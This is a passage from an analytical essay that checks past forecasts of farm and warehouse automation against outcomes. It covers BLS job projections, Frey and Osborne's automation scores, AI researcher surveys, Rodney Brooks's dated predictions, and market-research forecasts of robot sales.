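| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 610,000 | +2.7% | +0.8% | −12,000 |
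| All US occupations | 150,930,000 | +10.1% | +6.6% | −5,245,000 |

The Bureau got the direction of employment change wrong for laborers and farmworkers. Only industrial truck operators, most of whom drive forklifts, ended up with fewer jobs than projected. The projections imply 2% growth for the four occupations combined, but actual growth was 16%. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate, with an average error of 12 percentage points per occupation compared with the Bureau's 11.

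The error for freight laborers is larger than it looks, because the Bureau expected too many jobs in the economy as a whole, which should have raised its figure for laborers. If the Bureau had applied the share it had projected for laborers to the correct 2018 total, it would have projected 2.23 million laborers, about 728,000 too few.

Errors in different occupations largely canceled out, so the Bureau's projections are a good guide to broad groups but unreliable for a single occupation. For all the threatened occupations together, the Bureau projected growth of 7.8%, and employment grew by 7.5%. That total includes telemarketers, whose numbers fell by 51% when the Bureau had projected a fall of 11%.

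These occupations are also broader than the jobs robot makers are targeting. The farm group includes people who tend livestock and greenhouse plants. Only about 20% of stockers and order fillers work in the warehousing and storage industry, where robot adoption is most advanced. The government also revised its occupational categories in 2010, so an error of two or three points means little, but an error of 28 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

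### The projections for 2019 to 2029

The next set of projections that Handel examined cannot be checked until 2029, but one of them already looks far too low. The Bureau projected 2.15 million stockers and order fillers for 2029, 0.7% more than in 2019. workxyz's *Stockers and Order Fillers*, a web page that republishes the Bureau's data, gives 2.78 million, 30% more than in 2019. The page doesn't date this count but prints it beside the projections for 2024 to 2034. If the count is from 2024, the number of jobs would have to fall by about 5% a year to match the old projection. The Bureau now projects 8.5% growth between 2024 and 2034.

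The number of hand freight and stock laborers has hardly changed. The Bureau projected a rise of 4.2%, from 2.99 million in 2019 to 3.11 million in 2029, and workxyz's *Laborers and Freight, Stock, and Material Movers, Hand* gives 2.98 million. Both newer counts may leave out self-employed people, whom Handel's figures include, so the slight shortfall in laborers may not be real and the surplus of stockers may be even larger. Combined employment in the two occupations, which is unaffected by workers moving from one category to the other, has grown by about 12.5%, compared with a projected 2.8% for the whole decade.

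Total employment also grew faster than the Bureau projected. The Bureau expected 168.8 million jobs in 2029, but there were already 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). This accounts for only a small part of the growth in stocker jobs. The pandemic, which the Bureau left out of these projections, probably accounts for more, because it moved a lot of shopping online.

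Handel's figures for farmworkers and forklift drivers end in 2019, the starting year of the projections. Between 2018 and 2019 the farm group grew by 27,000 jobs, three times the 9,000 that the Bureau then projected for the next ten years. Forklift driver jobs grew by 20,000, slightly more than the Bureau projected for the decade. Another revision of the job categories took effect in 2019 and may have caused part of both increases.

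The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, projects that total US employment will rise by 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. The previous edition projected an increase of 5.2 million between 2024 and 2034.

### Online shopping and the scale effect

None of these misses proves that the Bureau misjudged automation, because an employment projection can also be wrong about how much the industry will grow. In the warehousing example, suppose that robots cut the order fillers' share of jobs to 27%, as the analysts expected, but online shopping expands the industry to 1.6 million jobs instead of 1.2 million. There would then be 432,000 order fillers, 44% more than at the start, instead of the projected 8% more.

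Handel suggests that the growth of online shopping may explain the rise in freight laborers. Robots may have contributed to that growth through the scale effect, because cheaper order filling lets retailers lower prices, and customers then order more. If robots cut the labor per order by 20%, orders have to rise by 25% to keep employment steady.

Much of the growth in warehouse employment would probably have happened without robots. The population grew, and people bought online what they used to buy in stores. Store customers pick their own goods, but companies have to pay someone to pick online orders. Amazon hired far more warehouse workers while it was installing robots.

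Employment figures alone are not enough to tell whether a forecast was wrong about demand or about machines. Suppose the Bureau assumed that each freight laborer would handle 25% more goods by 2018. To project 0.8% fewer laborers, it would also have had to assume that the total amount of goods would rise by 24%. The number of laborers actually rose by 27.5%. This could have happened because productivity grew as assumed but the amount of goods rose by 59%, or because the amount of goods grew as assumed but each laborer handled 3% less than before. Finding out which error occurred requires data on how much the warehouses shipped.

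The growth in farm jobs may have been due more to a lack of machines, since some growers were hiring more guest workers to pick by hand. The figures are also less certain, because the Bureau counts farmworkers by surveying households instead of employers. For 2019 to 2029, its analysts expected growth in farm production to slightly outweigh further mechanization.

The scale effect protects jobs only while demand grows fast enough. Handel suggests that warehouse employment may depend on whether machines' capabilities or customers' orders grow faster. If online shopping levels off while robots continue to improve, the number of jobs could fall, and a method that assumes past relationships will continue would probably be late in showing the decline.

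### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, also objected that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official projections allowed for normal technological progress but not for breakthroughs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they therefore estimated how likely it was that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk, and other researchers soon applied their scores to countries from Finland to South Africa.

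Frey and Osborne began by labeling 70 occupations by hand, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. They read each occupation's description in the O*NET database and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do the work if enough data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, perhaps after some simplification, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. According to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), 37 of the 70 got a 1.

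The group labeled forklift drivers but not fruit pickers, freight laborers or order fillers, so the scores for those three jobs come entirely from their statistical resemblance to other occupations.

Frey and Osborne measured resemblance using nine O*NET ratings that they took to represent the main obstacles to automation. Three cover perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions), two cover creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four cover social skills (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others). O*NET's examples of manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb for a low level, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible for a medium level, and open-heart surgery for a high level.

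A computer program called a classifier then learned how the nine ratings related to the labels. It gave each occupation a number f, which went up if occupations with similar ratings had a 1 and down if they had a 0. A standard formula turned f into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of zero gives a score of 50%, and an f of 1.9 gives 87%. An occupation unlike any of the 70 also scores 50%.

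Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, the classifier ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct, because the predictions were compared only with the group's own opinions.

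The table gives the automation-risk scores for farm and warehouse jobs. The last column shows the Brier score each would receive if machines still cannot do the whole job in 2033. As in the first section, a lower Brier score is better.

| Occupation | Automation-risk score | Labeled by hand? | Brier score if not automatable by 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | Yes, as 1 | 0.86 |
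| Miscellaneous agricultural workers | 0.87 | No | 0.76 |
| Hand freight and stock laborers | 0.85 | No | 0.72 |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 0.64 | No | 0.41 |
| Graders and sorters of farm products | 0.41 | No | 0.17 |
| Hand packers and packagers | 0.38 | No | 0.14 |

Frey and Osborne classed jobs scoring above 0.7 as high risk, a group that includes farmworkers and freight laborers but not order fillers. Their estimate that 47% of jobs are at high risk depends heavily on that threshold. Coelli and Borland calculate that a threshold of 0.5 would raise the share to 64% and a threshold of 0.9 would lower it to 31%. At 0.9, farmworkers and freight laborers would no longer be classed as high risk.

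The year 2033 comes from the phrase "perhaps a decade or two", counted from 2013. In surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will do a task, but Frey and Osborne gave no date for any single occupation. They wrote that one can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable only once it has been automated, "at some indeterminate point in the future". Taken literally, this means events could confirm a high score but never refute it. Using 2033 as a deadline makes the scores testable and gives them the most time that Frey and Osborne's range allows.

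### Why a fruit picker scored 0.87

The score for farmworkers is odd, because Frey and Osborne thought robots would struggle with this kind of work. Picking fruit among leaves involves handling irregular objects and recognizing things in a cluttered scene. They wrote that robots could not yet match people at either task, and that engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully within ten or twenty years.

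In Frey and Osborne's results, occupations that need skilled hands tend to have higher automation-risk scores. The average rating for manual dexterity is 36 in the high-risk group and 22 in the low-risk group, and cramped work is also more common in the high-risk group. Coelli and Borland traced the problem to the labels assigned by hand to the 70 occupations used to train the classifier. The ratings for dexterity and cramped work had no clear relation to whether an occupation was labelled automatable, while the creative and social ratings were much lower for those labelled automatable. Manual jobs usually require little originality or persuasion, so the classifier gave many of them high scores, and the need for dexterity in a job such as fruit picking did little to lower its score.

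Coelli and Borland also doubt that the group knew enough about the jobs. For example, it labeled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their listed tasks include interviewing workers and advising management. Technology experts may also overestimate the effects of their own field.

The farm score is easier to defend because "miscellaneous agricultural workers" covers more than picking. Frey and Osborne described agricultural vehicles, along with forklifts, as "imminently automatable", and driving a tractor along a field is much easier to automate than picking a peach. But an occupation was supposed to get a 1 only if machines could do everything in it, so one hard task should have kept the score down.

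### Did the scores predict employment?

Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 in 701 occupations, giving more weight to larger ones. The line that fitted best was

growth over five years = 13.0% − 6.6% × score

Occupations with higher automation-risk scores grew more slowly, and the relationship was unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations. The fitted line predicts growth of 7.3% for farmworkers, who scored 0.87, and 6.4% even for an occupation with a score of 1.

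They then tested whether the scores added anything to a simpler method. Since 2003, many economists have sorted jobs by whether they are routine, meaning that a worker can do them by following explicit rules, and by whether they are mainly manual or mental. These categories alone explained 8.2% of the variation. Adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised this to 8.4%, and the scores' own effect became too small to distinguish from zero. The slow growth was in routine mental work, such as clerical jobs, which grew by about 1%. Routine manual jobs grew about as fast as non-routine jobs.

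The test is fair, but it covers only five of the twenty years and does not show that the scores were unrelated to automation. The scores overlap a great deal with the older categories, since 81% of routine mental jobs were rated high-risk, compared with only 12% of non-routine mental jobs. Frey and Osborne's method mostly reproduced a pattern that economists already knew. Their idea about dexterity predicted job growth somewhat better than their scores did. Jobs that required the least perception and handling grew about six percentage points less than those in the middle, as one would expect if the need for dexterity protects jobs from automation.

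More recent warehouse figures fit the scores a little better. Since 2019, the number of stockers and order fillers (score 0.64) has risen by about 30%, while the number of freight laborers (score 0.85) has stayed flat. But two occupations are very weak evidence, and between 2008 and 2018 the number of laborers grew much faster than the number of stockers.

### The defense that a score measures feasibility

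Frey and Osborne can reply that employment is the wrong test. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any jobs that growth in demand might add. On this reading, a high score means only that machines could do the job, so a rise in warehouse employment does not refute it.

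Coelli and Borland accept this, so they looked only for some relationship between the scores and employment, not a close match. Others have been less careful. Handel refers to Frey and Osborne's "forecast of a 47-percent decline" in jobs, though they made no such forecast. Handel shows that a fall of that size would be unusual, because an occupation would have to lose about a quarter of its jobs in each of two decades. The occupations that shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018 held only 9% of US jobs. This calculation is useful against anyone who does predict such a decline.

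"The Future of Employment" did invite readers to mistake its scores for forecasts of adoption. It said that most workers in transportation and logistics were "likely to be substituted by computer capital", and that occupations with high scores would probably be automated relatively soon. Both are claims about adoption, which depends heavily on the factors the paper left out.

The defense also makes the standard for automation stricter in one respect, because a machine must be able to do every task in the occupation. A robot that could pick any product from any shelf would not by itself make order fillers automatable. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2017), whose work Coelli and Borland discuss, let the mix of tasks vary between workers in the same occupation and estimated that only 9% of US jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland think most of the gap between 9% and 47% comes from the coarser data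 behind the lower figure, which sorted workers into only 39 occupational groups, so the 9% estimate is not a reliable correction either.

The feasibility of automation has to be judged by what machines can do, not by how many people are employed. By that standard the farm score looks doubtful. According to Martin, robots that pick fresh apples selectively were still in development in 2024, and farmworkers pick other crops too. For the score to look accurate in 2033, engineers would have to solve the handling problems in under a decade, and Frey and Osborne themselves expected those problems to last.

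## Surveys of researchers and dated public predictions

Frey and Osborne fed expert opinions into a computer program, but other forecasters have simply stated what they expect machines to do and by when. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Around 1985, when the twenty years ended, researchers were only beginning to show that a camera and a robot arm could pick fruit from a tree. The social critic Jeremy Rifkin suggested in *The End of Work* (1995) that robots might soon take over many of the tasks left on farms. He gave no date, but if "soon" means within ten years, the forecast was wrong about fresh fruit, because people were still picking most of it by hand in 2005.

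People remember these two forecasts because they were bold, so they are poor evidence about experts in general. Surveys are a fairer test because hundreds of people answer the same question and the wording is recorded.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people in mid-2016, and 352 replied. They ran a very similar survey in 2022 and a much larger one in October 2023, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at any of six venues replied, 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares all three surveys.

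Each survey listed specific tasks and asked when each would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The question therefore covered only capability. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions often produce different answers, although they should match. In 2016, researchers asked for years gave a 50% chance of a machine writing a top-forty song within 10 years, while those asked for probabilities gave 27.5%.

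The tasks in the surveys did not include picking fruit or filling warehouse orders; the closest were folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and, from 2023, installing the wiring in a new house. The surveys also covered four occupations, and truck driver and retail salesperson are the closest of these to warehouse work. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform truck drivers by 2027 and retail workers by 2031, so neither date has arrived yet. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople in 10 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it to take 20.

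A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues found little sign of strong bias in 2023. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. A more basic problem is that most respondents specialized in machine learning, and many have probably never worked on robot hands.

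### Scoring the 2016 answers

Enough time has passed to score some of the 2016 survey's forecasts. The blog post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. The table shows eight of them, with the median answer for each in years from mid-2016.

| Task | 50% chance | 90% chance | Done by February 2023? |
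|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 10 | 15 | No |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 20 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 4 | 6 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | 20 | Yes |
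| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 90 | No |

Overall the researchers did fairly well. They had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and by the post's count, ten were. Eight tasks had reached their 50% date, and machines could do four of them, as well-calibrated forecasts would predict. The forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or closer by the same factor (0.29).

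As with the official job projections, errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. Machines managed six tasks before their 50% dates, all involving text, speech, images or code. Robots managed none of the three physical tasks, but only the laundry forecast was a clear miss, because its 50% date had passed around the end of 2021. The 50% dates for LEGO and the race have since passed, in mid-2026, and those forecasts now need scoring too. Several game-playing tasks also took longer than expected, so purely digital tasks were not always automated early.

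The 90% date for laundry also fell in mid-2026. Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but the task requires them to do it as well and as fast as a shop worker. In January 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the grasping in humanoid makers' videos as too slow to be useful, which suggests robots were not yet close. If they still fell short by mid-2026, the 90% forecast scores 0.81, which is very poor.

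Some forecasts in the 2023 survey probably erred in the other direction. Respondents expected six of 39 tasks to take longer than ten years. Five of these were intellectual work, including writing a machine-learning paper (19 years) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years). The sixth was wiring a house (17 years). AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics, so the 27-year forecast already looks too late, but electricians still wire houses.

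The researchers surveyed had also expected laundry folding to become feasible within ten years, well before any of the intellectual tasks. Their answers on laundry hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, while their dates for writing a bestseller moved about six years closer. Respondents apparently, and reasonably, treated the new language models as evidence about writing but not about robots.

### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

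The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents answered for "every task" and others for "all occupations". The table gives the years by which they saw an even chance of this happening.

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

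These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. For any year t, therefore,

P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar.

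Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question said to "think feasibility, not adoption". Finally, the people asked about occupations may have been influenced by earlier questions, which had them estimate dates for four specific jobs and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

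The last explanation seems the most plausible, because someone who has just thought of a very hard job will probably choose a date late enough for that job. The jobs that respondents named count against the physical-work explanation, which would matter most for farms and warehouses because it would mean that the 2047 date largely ignores manual work. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. If respondents had been worrying about dexterity, more of them would probably have named manual trades.

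Whatever the cause, neither date helps much in predicting when robots will pick fruit. The forecast changes by about seventy years depending on which question a writer quotes.

### Roboticists, AI researchers and the public

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) surveyed 101 roboticists, 200 AI researchers and 548 readers of a news website. The roboticists might be expected to know better than the others how hard physical work is to automate. Walsh asked which of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labeled by hand were at risk of automation in the next two decades.

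| Group | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | Even chance of human-level machines |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Website readers | 36.5 | 2039 |

Here "human-level" means able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the one Grace and colleagues used. The difference between the two groups of experts could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that working with robots makes people more cautious. The gap between experts and readers is much too large to be due to chance. But the readers were not typical of the public, because they had reached the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players, and the article had also described Frey and Osborne's report.

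Frey and Osborne's group had labeled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, the same number as the median reader and more than either group of experts. The comparison is rough because Frey and Osborne had asked what state-of-the-art equipment could do, while Walsh asked about the next twenty years. But the longer period should have raised the experts' count, so their lower figure is another reason to think the original labels counted too many occupations as automatable. The experts may still be wrong, and their answers cannot be fully scored until 2037.

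### Brooks's predictions

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now runs technology at Robust.AI, which makes robots for warehouses and factories. On January 1, 2018, he published *My Dated Predictions*, a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He argued there that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to be adopted after a demonstration. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he explained that he had been reacting to hype, including fears that all manual labor was about to disappear.

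He words most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a certain year, some as "by" a certain year, and a few as "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. The table lists the predictions most relevant to physical work, with his assessments from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
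|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Very slow progress on jointed hands |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No lab demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Scored as correct early |
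| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration; 2028 date scored as correct early |

He made no dated prediction about warehouses. The closest he came was to comment that suction grippers have become much better at picking from jumbled piles, both in laboratories and in routine use. In 2018 he had written that widely used robot hands and grippers had not improved in 40 years. His forecast about dexterous hands may well prove correct, but a warehouse robot that lifts packages by suction does not need one.

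Under the heading "What I Nearly Got Wrong", Brooks describes a prediction he left out because he had no expertise in the subject. When Bitcoin was trading at about $13,000, he almost named a date by which it would fall to $200. Leaving this out was sensible, but it means his published record covers only subjects on which he felt confident.

Brooks also published a prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this". Brooks does not count the prediction as a miss, because people at a remote center help the cars when they get stuck. That is a fair reading of "driverless", but passengers were already paying for rides with nobody at the wheel. The same dispute could arise over a picking robot with remote helpers, though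 a warehouse owner would care mainly about how much it saves on labor after paying the helpers.

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions that run to January 1, 2036. His prediction about humanoid robots, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" and that walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people without new types of mechanical systems. He doubts that current training methods will give robots a human sense of touch. The humanoid prediction will be harder to score than his earlier ones, because "pathetic" has no agreed measure and Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly. He thinks special-purpose grippers, including ones for fruit, could open up enormous markets, so he is not predicting that fruit-picking robots will fail. His company sells wheeled warehouse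 robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids.

### Skill or a bet on delay?

Brooks considers his record good, though a little too optimistic overall. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date, so "no earlier than 2030" will be correct even if a home robot never arrives. Brooks nevertheless describes his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as "in real danger" because nobody has shown a working prototype. He evidently meant them partly as estimates of when the robots would arrive, and those estimates may be far too early.

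Always predicting delay would also have done well. Brooks reproduces twenty predictions about self-driving cars that were circulating among executives in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. If only 5% of heavily promoted technologies arrived before some cautious date, a forecaster who knew nothing else could predict "no earlier than that date" for 20 of them and have a 36% chance of getting every one right (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

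Predictions are better evidence of skill when they can be wrong because the event comes either too early or too late. Brooks said that the next big idea in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published on it. Large language models fit that description in 2023, though he admits that he didn't know what the idea would be and was lucky with the year. His predictions that something would happen by a given year have done worse. He expected two US companies to have carried people into orbit by 2022, but the second did so in 2024. He expected space-tourism flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two operators has stopped flying to build new vehicles and the other has paused for two years.

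Brooks has also wrongly expected some developments to be slow. In 2023 he predicted that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*. That was much too pessimistic, and by January 2026 he was reporting real progress in coding assistants. He also did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, from 46 in the eight years before his predictions to 582 in total by the start of 2026. Generally expecting later dates does not seem to improve short-term AI forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

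Brooks probably does have some skill, since he knew which obstacles would delay robots in homes and did not simply choose the safest possible dates. But we would expect most of the same success so far from someone who doubted every ambitious timetable for a physical machine. His record is a good reason to distrust early dates for farm and warehouse robots, but much weaker evidence about when the robots will arrive.

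## Company timetables and market forecasts

Brooks sells warehouse robots but still expects physical machines to arrive late. Most others with something to sell have been far more optimistic. Market research firms sell reports on how fast robot sales will grow, start-ups need investors, and large companies want to justify their spending. Their forecasts usually contain a year and a number, but they are often hard to score because the available counts of robots differ so much.

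### Counting robots

The main public counts of robot sales come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, which surveys robot makers each year. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), makers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots. These totals cover 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. The IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

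Sales figures from different editions of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) report are not always comparable. In 2020, IFR put 2019 sales of professional service robots at $11.2 billion. A year later, after IFR adopted a new classification, its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2021* (2021) put 2019 sales at $6.0 billion. Sales in 2020 were $6.7 billion, which is 12% above the revised 2019 figure but 40% below the original one.

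Definitions matter even more for robots that pick, because IFR counts a mobile robot as a service robot but counts any arm it carries separately as an industrial robot. The transport and logistics figures therefore mostly measure how many machines carry goods and provide little information about item picking.

Other organizations count different sets of robots. ABI Research's *Mobile Robots Set to Reach 2.8 Million Shipments by 2030* (2024) gives 547,000 mobile robots shipped in 2023, across warehouses, factories, farms, hospitals and delivery services. The research firm Interact Analysis counted almost 150,000 that year, including only robots that move goods in factories and warehouses, according to The Robot Report's *Interact Analysis downgrades mobile robot forecast by 18%* (2024). IFR recorded 102,900 transport and logistics robots in 2024, up 14%, which implies about 90,000 in 2023.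 A forecast of 300,000 mobile robots for 2023 would therefore have been far too low by ABI Research's count and far too high by the other two.

One way around this is to compare growth instead of totals. Let F₀ and F₁ be the forecaster's figures for the starting year and the target year, and C₀ and C₁ the independent counts for the same years. Then

overestimate = (F₁ / F₀) / (C₁ / C₀)

If the forecaster's definition counts five times as many machines in both years, the factor of five cancels out. The method fails if the number of extra machines grows much faster or slower than the rest, so the result is approximate.

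### Farm robots

In July 2015 the research firm Tractica forecast that annual shipments of farm robots would rise from 33,000 that year to 992,000 by 2024, according to MRO Magazine's *Agricultural Robot Shipments to Reach Nearly 1 Million Units Annually by 2024* (2015). ReportLinker's *Agricultural Robots* (2016) gives the matching sales figures as $3 billion in 2015, $16.8 billion in 2020 and $73.9 billion in 2024. Sales would have had to grow by about 41% a year until 2020 and slightly faster after that.

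Tractica started from a much larger base than the trade body IFR did. IFR's *Publication of World Robotics 2016* (2016) shows that 6,440 field robots, worth $1.1 billion, were sold in 2015. Tractica included drones and driverless tractors in its total and forecast that the tractors alone would bring in $30.7 billion by 2024, according to Fierce Sensors' *Driverless Tractors and Drones to be Among the Key Applications*.

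Tractica's forecast of farm robot sales in 2020 was too high by a margin that differences in definition can't easily explain. It was two and a half times the $6.7 billion that IFR counted in sales of professional service robots of every kind that year. Medical robots made up $3.6 billion of IFR's total, transport robots just over $1 billion and hospitality robots about $0.25 billion, which leaves at most $1.9 billion for farm robots.

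Tractica's forecast looks better when judged by growth, but it was still about ten times too high. Tractica expected shipments to multiply by 30 between 2015 and 2024, while IFR's count roughly tripled, to the 19,500 farm robots reported in its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). The true error may be smaller, since farm drones may have sold faster than the machines IFR counts, and IFR's figures for the two years come from different editions.

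WinterGreen Research's forecast is harder to excuse. Robohub's *Agricultural robot market anticipated to reach $16.3 billion by 2020* (2014) gives the firm's estimate for 2013 as $817 million, close to the $1.0 billion that the trade body recorded for field robots in 2014. WinterGreen was evidently measuring a market of similar size, yet its figure for 2020 was more than eight times the most that farm robots can have earned in the official count. WinterGreen and Tractica started from very different estimates of the existing market but came within 3% of each other for 2020, so at least one of them must have needed an implausible growth rate. Their agreement might still have looked like confirmation at the time.

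The $16.8 billion forecast for farm-robot sales mostly covered tractors, drones and dairies, so even if accurate, it would have been weak evidence that robots would soon harvest fruit. In its report on 2021, IFR described robots as well established in milking cows, but robots for growing crops as "still in their early days".

### Warehouse robots

Tractica's warehouse forecast was no more accurate, although warehouse robots were selling well. Tractica predicted that shipments of warehouse and logistics robots would rise from 40,000 in 2016 to 620,000 in 2021, or 73% a year, and that sales would rise from $1.9 billion to $22.4 billion, according to Fierce Sensors' *Warehousing and Logistics Robot Shipments Will Reach 620,000 Units Annually by 2021*.

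IFR counted about 121,000 professional service robots in 2021, of which just over a third moved goods. Interact Analysis counted slightly more than 100,000 mobile robots, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Over 4 million Mobile Robots Installed by Q4 2027* (2022). Tractica's definition was wider and also included robot arms and the shuttles that run along storage racks, as DC Velocity reported. The world's factories installed more than 500,000 industrial robots in 2021, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Together with the service robots, that makes roughly 620,000. Leaving shuttles aside, Tractica's forecast would have come true only if nearly every new robot arm, cleaning robot and surgical robot had gone to a warehouse.

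By 2019 Tractica had become more optimistic. It estimated that 194,000 warehousing and logistics robots were shipped in 2018 and forecast shipments of 938,000 in 2022, with sales of $30.8 billion, according to Robotics 24/7's *Warehousing and Logistics Robot Shipments to Approach 1M Units Annually by 2022*.

*50,000 Warehouses to Use Robots by 2025 as Barriers to Entry Fall* (2019), from the market research firm ABI Research, forecast that more than 4 million robots would be installed in more than 50,000 warehouses by 2025, up from just under 4,000 warehouses in 2018. The forecasts for robots and for warehouses fared very differently. ABI expected same-day delivery to create the demand, rental contracts to bring robots within reach of medium-sized retailers, and better computer vision to let robots pick a wider range of products.

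ABI's forecast for the number of warehouses using robots was about right, at least by its own count. ABI Research's *Number of Warehouses Using Robotics* (2025) projects 128,893 by 2032, after growth of 13.8% a year from 2024, which implies about 46,000 in 2024 and 52,000 in 2025. ABI must be counting some fairly light uses of robots, because Interact Analysis found only 5,500 sites with order-fulfillment robots in 2024, according to Automated Warehouse's *Geek+ maintains its global AMR market share lead for seventh year*.

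ABI's forecast of 4 million robots was far too high. If makers had sold as many transport and logistics robots in every year from 2019 to 2025 as they did in 2025, the total would be about 820,000. The trade body's survey may miss the robots Amazon builds for itself, and CFO Dive reported that Amazon announced its millionth in 2025. Adding all of those brings the total to 1.8 million, less than half of ABI's figure. The survey misses other makers too, but for the forecast to be right, they would have to have sold more robots than everyone else combined.

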